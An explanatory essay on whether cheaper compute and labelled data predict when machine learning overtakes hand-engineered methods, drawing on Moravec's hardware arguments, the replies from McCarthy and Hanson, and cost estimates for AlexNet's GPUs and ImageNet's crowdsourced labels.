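# Does the falling cost of compute and data predict when machine learning overtakes hand-built methods?

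## What does it mean for a learned method to become affordable?

In several fields of artificial intelligence, programs that learn from data have replaced programs that people designed by hand. The question is whether each replacement came soon after a research group could afford the necessary computing power and data. In the familiar case of image recognition, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) dates the turning point to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that took five or six days to train on two graphics processors, won the yearly ImageNet competition.

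A learned method is a system whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure fits to data or to the system's own play. An engineered method is a system whose features, rules or evaluation are designed mainly by people. A chess program that judges positions with a hand-written formula is engineered, even if a computer tunes the formula's weights. The crossover is the date when a learned method first beats the best engineered method on the field's accepted test.

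Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to fit a system's parameters, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPUs, graphics processors first sold for games, perform many of these operations in parallel, which suits neural networks because training them is largely matrix multiplication. Google later designed its own chip for neural-network arithmetic, the TPU, whose first generation ran trained networks but did not train them. Many learned methods also need labelled data, examples paired with the answer to be learned, such as an image with its category or a sentence with its translation.

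Learned methods tend to need more compute and data than engineered ones, and Thompson and colleagues illustrate why with a small simulation. They compared four models on a prediction problem with 1,000 candidate variables, of which only ten matter. An "oracle" uses the right ten, and an "expert" uses nine of them and one wrong one. A flexible model fits all 1,000, and a regularised model does the same but with a penalty for every variable it keeps. To match the oracle's performance with 15 observations, the flexible model needs 1,500 and the regularised one 175. The expert does better than the regularised model while data are scarce, but its accuracy then stalls because it lacks one relevant variable, and the regularised model overtakes it. The penalty greatly reduces the data needed but reduces computation much less, since the computer still has to estimate a thousand coefficients.

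This example uses linear regression as an analogy for neural networks, and real experts keep revising their list of variables while a rival method catches up. Still, it shows how a crossover can happen. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about whole families of models: one family can outperform another when data are scarce and do worse when they are plentiful, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) may require abundant compute even if its competitors do not.

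### From a requirement to a date

The affordability threshold is the first date on which a stated budget covers the compute and data that a learned method needs. The lag is the time from that date to the crossover.

Suppose that the requirement costs K times the budget today, and that its price halves every h years. After one halving it costs K/2 times the budget, after n halvings K/2ⁿ, and it fits the budget once 2ⁿ = K. That takes log₂(K) halvings, so the wait in years is

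T = h × log₂(K).

For K = 1,000, the logarithm is just under 10, so the wait is about 20 years if h = 2 and about 10 years if h = 1.

Errors in the requirement K change the predicted date relatively little. If the estimate of K is ten times too low, the date is too early by log₂(10), or about 3.3, halvings, which is under seven years when prices halve every two years. Errors in the halving time h matter more, because h multiplies the whole wait.

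Recent sales data put h, the time it takes the price of a given amount of computing to halve, at 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in computing, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money buyers spent on them, and found that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, which has an update dated November 2026, still gives that rate. An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found a longer halving time of 2.46 years. For the GPUs common in machine-learning research, the figure was 2.07 years, but the researchers suspected that this partly reflected laboratories moving to better GPUs, and they preferred roughly 2.5. Earlier estimates by other researchers ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

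| Halving time | Basis | Wait for K = 1,000 | Shift from a tenfold error in K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | worked example | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | 17 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 years | worked example | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.46 years | Epoch AI, GPUs released 2006–2021 | 25 years | 8.2 years |
| 4.4 years | slowest earlier estimate | 44 years | 14.6 years |

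A single h also leaves out how unevenly prices move. In Epoch AI's recent series, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The series uses purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, but small groups usually rent, and rents can rise even while performance per dollar improves for buyers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, Nvidia's previous main training chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that by the autumn even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. These increases moved the threshold further away that year for groups that rented.

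A modest mistake about how accurate the learned method must be can make K wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Thompson and colleagues argue that compute should grow at least with the fourth power of performance, because halving the error takes at least four times the data, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the compute, and the price of compute must halve four times to offset that. Among published ImageNet models, they found something nearer the ninth power for the computation in one pass through the network, and about the fourteenth for the hardware used in training. If the last figure is right and the engineered competitor halves its error rate in the meantime, the price must halve fourteen more times before the learned method becomes affordable.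 These exponents come from regressions across very different models and leave much of the variation unexplained, so they are not a law, but they do suggest that such large errors in K are easy to make.

### When the requirement shrinks as well

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a task needs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two successive conversions: hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time, and the formula adds their rates of improvement, measured in halvings per year.

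Suppose the price of an operation halves every two years. A method that costs a thousand times the available budget would then become affordable in about twenty years. Better algorithms shorten the wait by reducing the number of operations needed. Epoch AI estimates that improvements in image-recognition algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, they add 1.33 halvings of cost per year to the 0.5 from falling prices, and the wait drops to about five and a half years. The confidence interval on the nine-month estimate is 4 to 25 months, which gives a wait of about three to ten years.

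Actual prices have fallen at about this speed. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, or 1.9 halvings per year. For language models, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 TPUs for a week and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score on a standard set of tests for about $73, so the price had halved roughly every nine months. The lower price in each case is for repeating a known result with the benefit of what people learned afterwards, whereas the first team to attempt something also has to pay for its failed attempts.

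The same calculation applies to data. The cost of labelling is the number of labels times the price per label, so a million labels at five cents each cost $50,000, and K is that total divided by the budget. But people do the labelling, and nothing guarantees that their prices will halve steadily. Better algorithms also help less with data than with compute. Epoch AI attributes over three quarters of algorithmic progress in image recognition to more effective use of compute, and the rest to more effective use of data. Since the budget must cover both compute and labels, whichever cost falls more slowly tends to determine when the method becomes affordable.

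The price of labels can also drop to zero when a labelled dataset is published. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, describe both training data and computing power as bottlenecks for deep learning, and trace the origin of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images that became one of the field's standard tests. Graduate students did most of the labelling around a summer school in 2008. Once the set was public, any other group could get the labels for free and work with them on a personal computer. No invoice records the time the students spent labelling, which is one reason a data threshold is harder to date than a compute threshold.

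### Necessary, soon, or predictable

People who credit cheap hardware with the success of a learned method may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before. The necessity claim is that the method does not overtake hand-built methods until it is affordable. The timing claim adds that it overtakes them soon after becoming affordable. The forecasting claim adds that someone could have predicted when this would happen.

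Useful evidence that a learned method must become affordable before it wins comes from methods that fell short while compute was scarce and won, in much the same form, once it was plentiful. Neural networks provide a fair amount of this evidence. Thompson and colleagues cite Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first ones and warned in 1960 that adding connections soon overburdened a conventional computer. Souza and colleagues quote a later recollection that the computers of the 1980s and 1990s could handle only "almost toy-sized problems" with this approach. It would count against the claim if even one learned method won while what it required still cost more than the stated budget.

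Testing the timing claim requires lags from many fields, chosen without regard to how things turned out. A list of famous victories leaves out fields where a learned method has been cheap enough for years but still loses, or where nobody has tried one. A hardware overhang is a period when existing hardware could support a capability that nobody has yet built, and the timing claim rules out long ones. An overhang can occur because something other than hardware is missing. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* mentions software packages that automatically compute the derivatives needed for training; before these existed, a group with enough GPUs still had a lot of programming to do. "Soon" also has to mean a period longer than the uncertainty about when the threshold was crossed. If the requirement is uncertain by a factor of ten and prices halve every two years, a measured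 lag of three years is indistinguishable from zero.

Testing the forecasting claim takes a compute requirement, a price trend and a budget, all written down before the crossover and precise enough to turn out wrong. Most retrospective accounts instead take the requirement from the winning system's training run, look up when that much computing became cheap, and find that the date fits. It has to fit on the winner's own budget, because whoever trained the system could evidently afford to. These accounts therefore make it true by construction that affordability is necessary for a crossover, but they don't test whether affordability can predict one, because nobody knew the requirement until the system had won.

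The compute needed for a result also depends on the algorithms available at the time. A team using the methods of a decade earlier might have needed far more compute for the same result, or might not have reached it with any amount. Epoch AI found that estimates of how fast algorithms improve can differ about tenfold depending on whether the target is an easy or a difficult level of performance. So a task may have no single compute requirement that a historian could project backwards. A fair test would take an estimate made at the time, for instance by extrapolating from smaller learned systems that had not yet beaten hand-built methods, and compare the date it implied with what happened.

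### Whose budget

When a learned method becomes affordable depends on the buyer's budget. Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with little to spend. All three benefit from the same falling costs, but those with more to spend reach a given capability sooner. By the formula, an actor who can spend a thousand times as much as another reaches it ten cost halvings earlier. That is twenty years if only hardware prices fall, halving every two years, and five or six years if algorithms also improve at the rate above.

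Gaps this large are realistic. Thompson and colleagues compare AlexNet, which used two GPUs, with NoisyStudent, a 2019 image-recognition system that trained on about 1,000 TPUs for six days. Training costs are also rising 3.5 times a year, according to *Trends in AI*, so a leading company's growing budget brings the threshold closer faster than falling chip prices do. The same chip can also cost different buyers different amounts. Epoch AI prices Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is probably well below what an outside buyer would pay.

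A research-group budget, meaning what one academic laboratory or small company team can spend on a project, is a useful yardstick only if it is stated as an amount of money or a number of machines. Once that amount is fixed, the lag can be negative, because a rich company may produce the crossover years before any university group could have paid for it. Such a case contradicts the necessity claim for research groups but not for companies. The budget also has to be set before anyone looks at the crossover date, since a thousandfold range of budgets spreads the threshold over ten halvings of cost, and some budget in that range will usually make the lag look short.

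## Why did Moravec think hardware sets the pace of AI?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who studied at Stanford and later worked at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early and detailed case for the timing claim. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. He meant the hardware available to a single research program, which can stay the same for decades while computing in general gets cheaper. He had begun to worry about computing power more than twenty years earlier, while trying to make a computer see.

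### Too slow to see

In the early 1970s Moravec worked on stereo vision, which judges distance by comparing two images. He used a PDP-10, the mainframe that became standard in AI laboratories. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that the machine was hugely inadequate for even stereo vision in real time.

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) estimates how far computers fell short of the processing speed of human vision. One simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness from every point, took a PDP-10 computer at least 160 seconds on a picture of a million points. Moravec estimated that human vision performs 10,000 such operations a second, because it processes ten images a second, each through about a thousand layers. That made the PDP-10 about 1.6 million times too slow, or 100,000 times if a clever program could skip most of the work.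 The estimate assumes that the rest of the visual system computes as intensively as the retina.

Moravec compared AI to early aviation. With a powerful engine, people can fly a poor design and improve it by testing, but with a weak one they have to work out a nearly perfect design on paper. He thought researchers with slow computers were similarly looking for shortcuts that might not exist. Faster machines would let them try several inefficient programs and learn from the results. In his argument, computing power therefore speeds up the search for a working program as well as running the finished one.

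John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and a pioneer of AI, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the field's ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought that existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. He also used Moravec's own figures to argue that more than speed was missing. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only speed, McCarthy argued, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a vision program that worked correctly but slowly.

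This is a good objection to the idea that hardware was all that AI lacked. It weakens the aviation argument less, because a researcher who waits two days for each result can't try many things. McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted. That concession matters more to the history of learned methods than whether a 1976 computer could have been intelligent in principle.

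McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that when a program needed a great deal of computation to match people, its designers did not understand the task. By that standard, a learned method can outperform the alternatives through heavy computation even though its designers don't understand the task. He also reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so no one could predict when human-level AI would arrive. If he was right about that, we can't predict it from the falling price of computers either.

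### The big freeze

In 1976 Moravec wrote that computers were improving tenfold every five years but that AI had little to show for it. By 1998 he had a further explanation, that AI researchers had not gotten the extra computing power. He estimated that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

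In *The big freeze*, a captioned chart from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to dilution. Funding fell and the number of machines rose, so cheaper computing gave more researchers a computer but did not give any of them a faster one. The prices below are from his 1998 paper, except for the PDP-10's, which is from *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978).

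| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | under 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $500,000 new | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The formula for the waiting time, T = h × log₂(K), assumes a fixed budget. During the freeze, the budget for one program shrank about as fast as the price of computing, so K hardly changed. A method that needed 10 MIPS was roughly ten times too expensive for a typical researcher in 1970 and still ten times too expensive in 1985. After 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper machines, so as prices fell they bought faster ones instead. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, or about nine doublings in the eight years after 1990.

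Computer chess is a rough comparison group, because manufacturers who wanted publicity lent chess programmers their largest machines. According to Moravec, the program that won the 1977 Minnesota Open ran on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. Chess programs kept improving through the freeze, as his theory predicts. But they turn extra speed directly into deeper search, and other kinds of program may not gain as much.

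The figures for AI laboratories are Moravec's own estimates of typical machines, and they depend on which machines he had in mind. Elsewhere in the 1998 paper he put "widely available computers" at 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, ten times the figure he gave for AI programs. With speeds doubling every year, a tenfold difference shifts the date when computers reach any given speed by more than three years.

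### From hand-made programs to trained ones

Moravec drew on thirty years of computer vision for a ladder of tasks, each needing about ten times the speed of the one before.

| Speed | What a vision program can do | Moravec's evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MIPS | track a white line or spot | real-time tracking programs |
| 10 MIPS | follow complex grey patches | smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
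| 100 MIPS | follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | long trips by Navlab, a self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | get a coarse sense of three-dimensional space | medium-resolution stereo programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | find three-dimensional objects in clutter | slow demonstrations on 10-MIPS machines |

The last row is an extrapolation. Programs that picked objects out of a bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. They were the slow demonstrations McCarthy had asked for in 1976, at least for one narrow task. They also show that people could invent a method well before they had the hardware to make it practical. The ladder is therefore better evidence about when a robot could use a technique than about when someone could discover it.

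Moravec thought that the best kind of program also changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from hand-crafted programs that wasted as little computation as possible. At 100 MIPS, a program could test its input against a wide range of hypotheses, with so many parameters that learning procedures adjusted them better than "overburdened programmers" could. Memory grew with speed, at roughly a megabyte per MIPS. Programmers could write a few hundred thousand bytes of robot software by hand, but once programs reached tens of millions of bytes, most of their content came from examples. Unlike the expert in Thompson and colleagues' simulation, who lacked a variable, Moravec's programmers may know what matters but have too many numbers to set.

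Moravec's main example of a crossover was optical character recognition, in which computers read printed text. Good programs appeared at the end of the 1980s, as ordinary machines reached 10 MIPS. They relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and did very little learning. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned entirely from data. Moravec saw the same pattern in handwriting recognition, which the Post Office used to sort mail.

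He gave no error rates for these programs and did not compare them on a common test. His account is informed testimony that the two changes happened in the same order, but it doesn't establish when the crossover happened or that 100 MIPS was required. He was also describing past events, not making a forecast.

Moravec's speech example is more specific. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe any English speaker using a vocabulary of several thousand words. A learning procedure fitted its word detectors to hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers, whom the group rewarded with pizza and ice cream. The system ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. It reaches Moravec's 100-MIPS threshold only if we count those circuits. It also needed the recordings, which a faster computer would not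 have supplied.

All these figures are speeds, not amounts of training compute. A program that trains in a week at 100 MIPS can train in ten weeks at 10 MIPS, if its data fit in memory, so a group willing to wait could train it before 100-MIPS machines were available. Moravec noted that large computers could do the training and pass the results to smaller ones. The 100-MIPS figure may therefore be a better guide to when ordinary machines could run learned programs than to when a laboratory could first train them.

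### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) found the hypothesis hopeful but thought Moravec had ignored obvious objections. Hanson first asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

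Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need one. A few laboratories received Connection Machines, but these were hard to use. In 1992 he had spent a sabbatical at the manufacturer, trying half a dozen ways to fit his robot-mapping program onto a machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He said that other users had the same experience.

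This is a fairly good answer about the fastest machines, although it rests mainly on one person's experience with one program. It is weaker for learning, because Moravec mentioned in the same reply that he had run learning programs on a few dozen networked workstations for weeks over the holidays. Nobody could control a robot that way, since other people needed their computers back, but it gave him far more computing power for training than a typical single machine would have.

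Generalising from the Connection Machine, he also argued that special-purpose hardware usually took about five years to become usable, and that by then ordinary computers were cheaper. When the engineer Dan Clemmensen pointed to the custom chips in the chess computer Deep Blue, Moravec granted that there were exceptions. He mentioned graphics hardware, which was beginning to supplement ordinary processors and was used to train AlexNet fourteen years later.

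Moravec found the suggestion about firing researchers harder to answer. He calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would provide each with a hundred times the power, worth about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the proposal would still be worthwhile by Moravec's own logic, because a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers would leave each with ten times as much.

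Moravec then built a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Reaching human level takes a millionfold increase in power, or about twenty doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each have enough power in year 20. If the funder fires half of them and doubles the power of the rest, they have enough in year 19. With 125 researchers, the date is year 17. With ten, each using a $10 million supercomputer, it is year 14.

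The small team gets the hardware six years sooner but has to make the same discoveries. In 20 years, 1,000 people put in 20,000 person-years of work, while ten people put in 140 over 14 years. Moravec did not believe that ten researchers could do enough trial and error, because many contributions depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

That is a reasonable answer to Hanson, but it changes the claim. Hardware now sets the earliest possible date, and the number of people searching helps to decide how long after that date the discovery comes. Hanson wrote that the model was only a start and still needed a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers will produce with a given amount of computing. He noted that if adding workers never reduced their efficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware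 became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. The exchange ended without a production function, so it gave no way to calculate the lag.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there, and had gone into fields where they thought the bottleneck was knowledge. Evidence from the first group of fields does not show that faster computers would help in the second. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by studying only the conscious surface of thought, since unconscious intuition needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Hanson asked directly whether Moravec's claim might fail when it came to acquiring that knowledge. Moravec did not answer the question, but said that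 computing power was the pacing factor under current circumstances and that larger systems would need much more data gathering.

Moravec had better evidence available from EQP, a theorem-proving program that settled a mathematical conjecture in 1996 after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS, it would have taken nearly five years. Computing power clearly mattered for this kind of abstract reasoning, but this is a single case, and EQP used search rather than learning. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allowed that the idea that hardware was sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called it preposterous for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone could overwhelm a computer.

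Moravec's own account of character recognition suggests a fuller reply to Hanson. If a program can learn from examples what experts would otherwise have to write down, the field is limited by computing power and data rather than by knowledge. Hardware can then set the pace, provided the examples exist and somebody has a learning method that works. Moravec was less reliable on the choice of method. He told another commentator, Anders Sandberg, that for robots, learning schemes more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior".

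## Did image recognition change when GPUs and ImageNet became affordable?

Most computer-vision researchers still shared Moravec's doubts about neural networks in 2012. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton.

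AlexNet competed in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

### Hand-designed and learned features

The runner-up analysed each photograph in mostly hand-designed stages. It took many overlapping patches and described each one using a fixed recipe. The best-known recipe, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch. It then combined the descriptions into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that captures how the photograph's patches differ from patches in general. It used the labels only at the end, to fit a classifier to these lists. The entry averaged several such classifiers.

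AlexNet is a convolutional network, which learns its own descriptions of images from their pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each made of three 11-by-11 grids of weights, one for each colour. The network slides every filter across the photograph and calculates how strongly each spot matches it. Each of the next four layers does the same with the output of the layer before it. Three more layers turn the result into a score for each category. The weights start random, and after every 128 images the training procedure adjusts all 60 million of them slightly to reduce the error.

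After training, many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. Nobody had specified these filters, though people had previously built similar detectors by hand. People still chose the number and arrangement of the layers, and the same filter was applied across the whole picture. This assumes that a useful pattern can appear anywhere, and it greatly reduces the number of weights to learn.

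The 15.3% figure overstates what the team got from the contest's own 1.2 million training images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give results for several versions:

| Version | Labelled training images | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 1.2 million | 16.4% |
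| One larger network, pre-trained on all of ImageNet | 15 million, then 1.2 million | 16.6% |
| Average of the five and two pre-trained networks | both sets | 15.3% |

This is why histories give different winning scores. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, lists AlexNet at 16.4%. The first row matters most for dating the affordability threshold, because a single network trained on 1.2 million images was already eight percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

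### What the training run cost

Krizhevsky trained the networks in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two GTX 580 graphics cards. Training one network took five to six days, or about 264 GPU-hours. Epoch AI puts the card's peak speed at 1.58 trillion operations per second, so training it can't have used more than about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The true figure is lower, because no program keeps a GPU fully busy. We can estimate it from the sizes of the layers. The second layer, for instance, has 186,624 units, and each multiplies 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights by the values beneath them, which makes 224 million multiplications. All eight layers together need about 0.7 billion, plus as many additions, or 1.4 billion operations to classify one image. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, for a total of 4.3 billion. Krizhevsky ran through the 1.2 million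 images about 90 times, so training took

4.3 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

That is about 31% of the maximum, which reflects well on Krizhevsky's programming. At 5% utilisation, each run would have taken about a month.

The card cost $500 when Nvidia released it in late 2010, but Epoch AI uses a price of around $300 in its simulation of how large a training run 2012 GPUs could have supported. The pair therefore cost between $600 and $1,000, excluding the rest of the computer. If the cards lasted three years, one training run used up $3 to $5 of their value.

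According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. A full run took five and a half days, so a year had room for 66 of them, and the whole project may have used dozens of times the compute of the final run. The extra runs hardly raised the cost for someone who owned the cards, but they would have for someone renting by the hour.

Krizhevsky and colleagues could have won with half the hardware. They also trained a smaller network on a single card, and its top-5 error was only 1.2 points higher, which would still have beaten the runner-up comfortably. A winning run therefore became affordable at least one halving of price before the actual one did.

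Hand-designed methods also took a lot of computing time. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, reported in her talk *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010) that fitting a simple classifier to hand-designed features took one processor about an hour per category, or more than a year for 10,000 categories. A better version took six years, and even on a cluster a single experiment lasted weeks. At the same rates, 1,000 categories would take one processor about six weeks with the simple version and seven months with the better one. Both figures are probably too high for the contest, which used fewer images than those experiments. Still, a laboratory that could afford the computers to compete with hand-designed features could probably also afford two gaming cards.

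### What the labels cost

Before ImageNet, a typical set of photographs was small enough for a few people to label. PASCAL VOC, the contest that inspired ImageNet's, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. The first ImageNet contest had 1.46 million images, including those for testing, in 1,000 categories.

Li began ImageNet in 2006 to illustrate every noun in English. Her team searched the web for pictures of, say, a German shepherd, and then had people discard the wrong ones. For mammals, the searches returned an average of 10,500 candidates per category, of which 26% were right.

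Her original plan was for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, and three people to check every candidate. A person can judge at most two images per second, so the checking would take

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds,

or 19 years without a break. That is more than 80 years of full-time work. Li's group tried hiring undergraduates and then considered letting software do part of the selection. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, explain their objection to the second idea: a dataset that machines produce can only be as good as the best algorithms of its time.

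ImageNet's creators had its images labelled through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people small sums for short online tasks. ImageNet grew from no images in July 2008 to 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts such labelling as "ghost work", a term from the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri.

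Some workers were careless and some categories were difficult, so the group needed several votes per image but wanted to pay for as few as possible. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, at least ten people voted on a small sample from each category to show how reliable a given level of agreement was. For the remaining images, the system collected votes only until the label was likely enough to be correct. Five people might need to agree that an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found five errors.

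In their talks, Li and Deng report the number of workers and images but not the cost, so any price is an estimate. If 26% of candidate images pass, the rate for mammals, people would have to check about 4.9 million candidates to get the contest's 1.28 million training images. At three votes per candidate and two votes per second, this would take about 2,050 hours, or one person's working year. At an assumed $5 an hour, it would cost about $10,000. At a quarter of that speed and $10 an hour, it would cost about $80,000.

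These rough figures suggest that the labels cost at least ten times as much as the graphics cards. A well-funded laboratory could have paid for the contest's portion of ImageNet, though perhaps not for all of it. Ars Technica reports that the full project strained Li's research budget, but other researchers got the labels for free. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) introduced the dataset with 3.2 million images, and the first contest followed in 2010.

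KubeDojo's *Chapter 40* dates the announcement of Mechanical Turk to November 2005, more than two and a half years before Li's group says it discovered crowdsourcing. Few other researchers were looking for a way to label a million images because few thought it worthwhile. In 2007, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Princeton Engineering that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people didn't see why collecting a dataset would be interesting.

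### The same run in 2007 and 2002

The table roughly estimates what AlexNet's two graphics cards would have cost before 2012, starting from $1,000 for the pair in that year. It uses three price trends: the one Epoch AI found for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and the fastest and slowest that other researchers had estimated earlier.

| Year | Price halves every 1.5 years | Every 2.46 years | Every 4.4 years |
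| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2007 | $10,000 | $4,100 | $2,200 |
| 2002 | $102,000 | $17,000 | $4,800 |

A research group with $10,000 to spend could have bought enough computing power by about 2004 at the middle rate, or by 2007 at the fastest rate. A group could also have spent only $1,000 and waited longer for each run. At the middle rate, one run would then have taken about three weeks in 2007 and three months in 2002, so Krizhevsky's year of adjustments would have allowed only 16 runs in 2007 or four in 2002, instead of 66. This is a small-scale example of Moravec's aviation argument.

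The prices for 2002 are too low, because a researcher could not easily have used GPUs then. Programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues nevertheless ran a convolutional network on a GPU in 2006. Nvidia made this much easier in 2007 with CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its GPUs. Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs to train large networks in 2009, and Dan Cireşan and colleagues used them to recognise handwritten digits in 2010. The table also leaves out memory. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that GPU memory was one of the two main limits on the size of their network, which needed two 3-gigabyte cards. Older cards had less memory, so a group in 2007 would have had to split the network among more of them.

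Large networks could also be trained on ordinary processors, but this was expensive. In 2012, researchers at Google trained a very large network on 16,000 processor cores. The following year, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of similar size on a few machines with GPUs. AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, won the ImageNet competition in 2012, so judging the cost of large networks by Google's cluster that year would have led to the wrong conclusion that no university group could afford them.

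### What besides cost had changed

All these prices are for AlexNet as Krizhevsky built it in 2012, and some of its parts were new. The most important for cost was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Earlier networks mostly used functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs and so give the training procedure little information about which way to adjust the weights. When Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a small network on the labelled images of CIFAR-10, it reached a 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh.

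If the same factor applied to AlexNet, a group that used tanh would have needed $6,000 in cards in 2012 and about $25,000 in 2007. With a budget of $10,000, it would have reached the threshold in about 2010 instead of 2004. This one-line change to the formula would therefore have saved the group more than six years of waiting for GPU prices to fall. The factor may well differ for a larger network, but Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with networks of this size using the older units.

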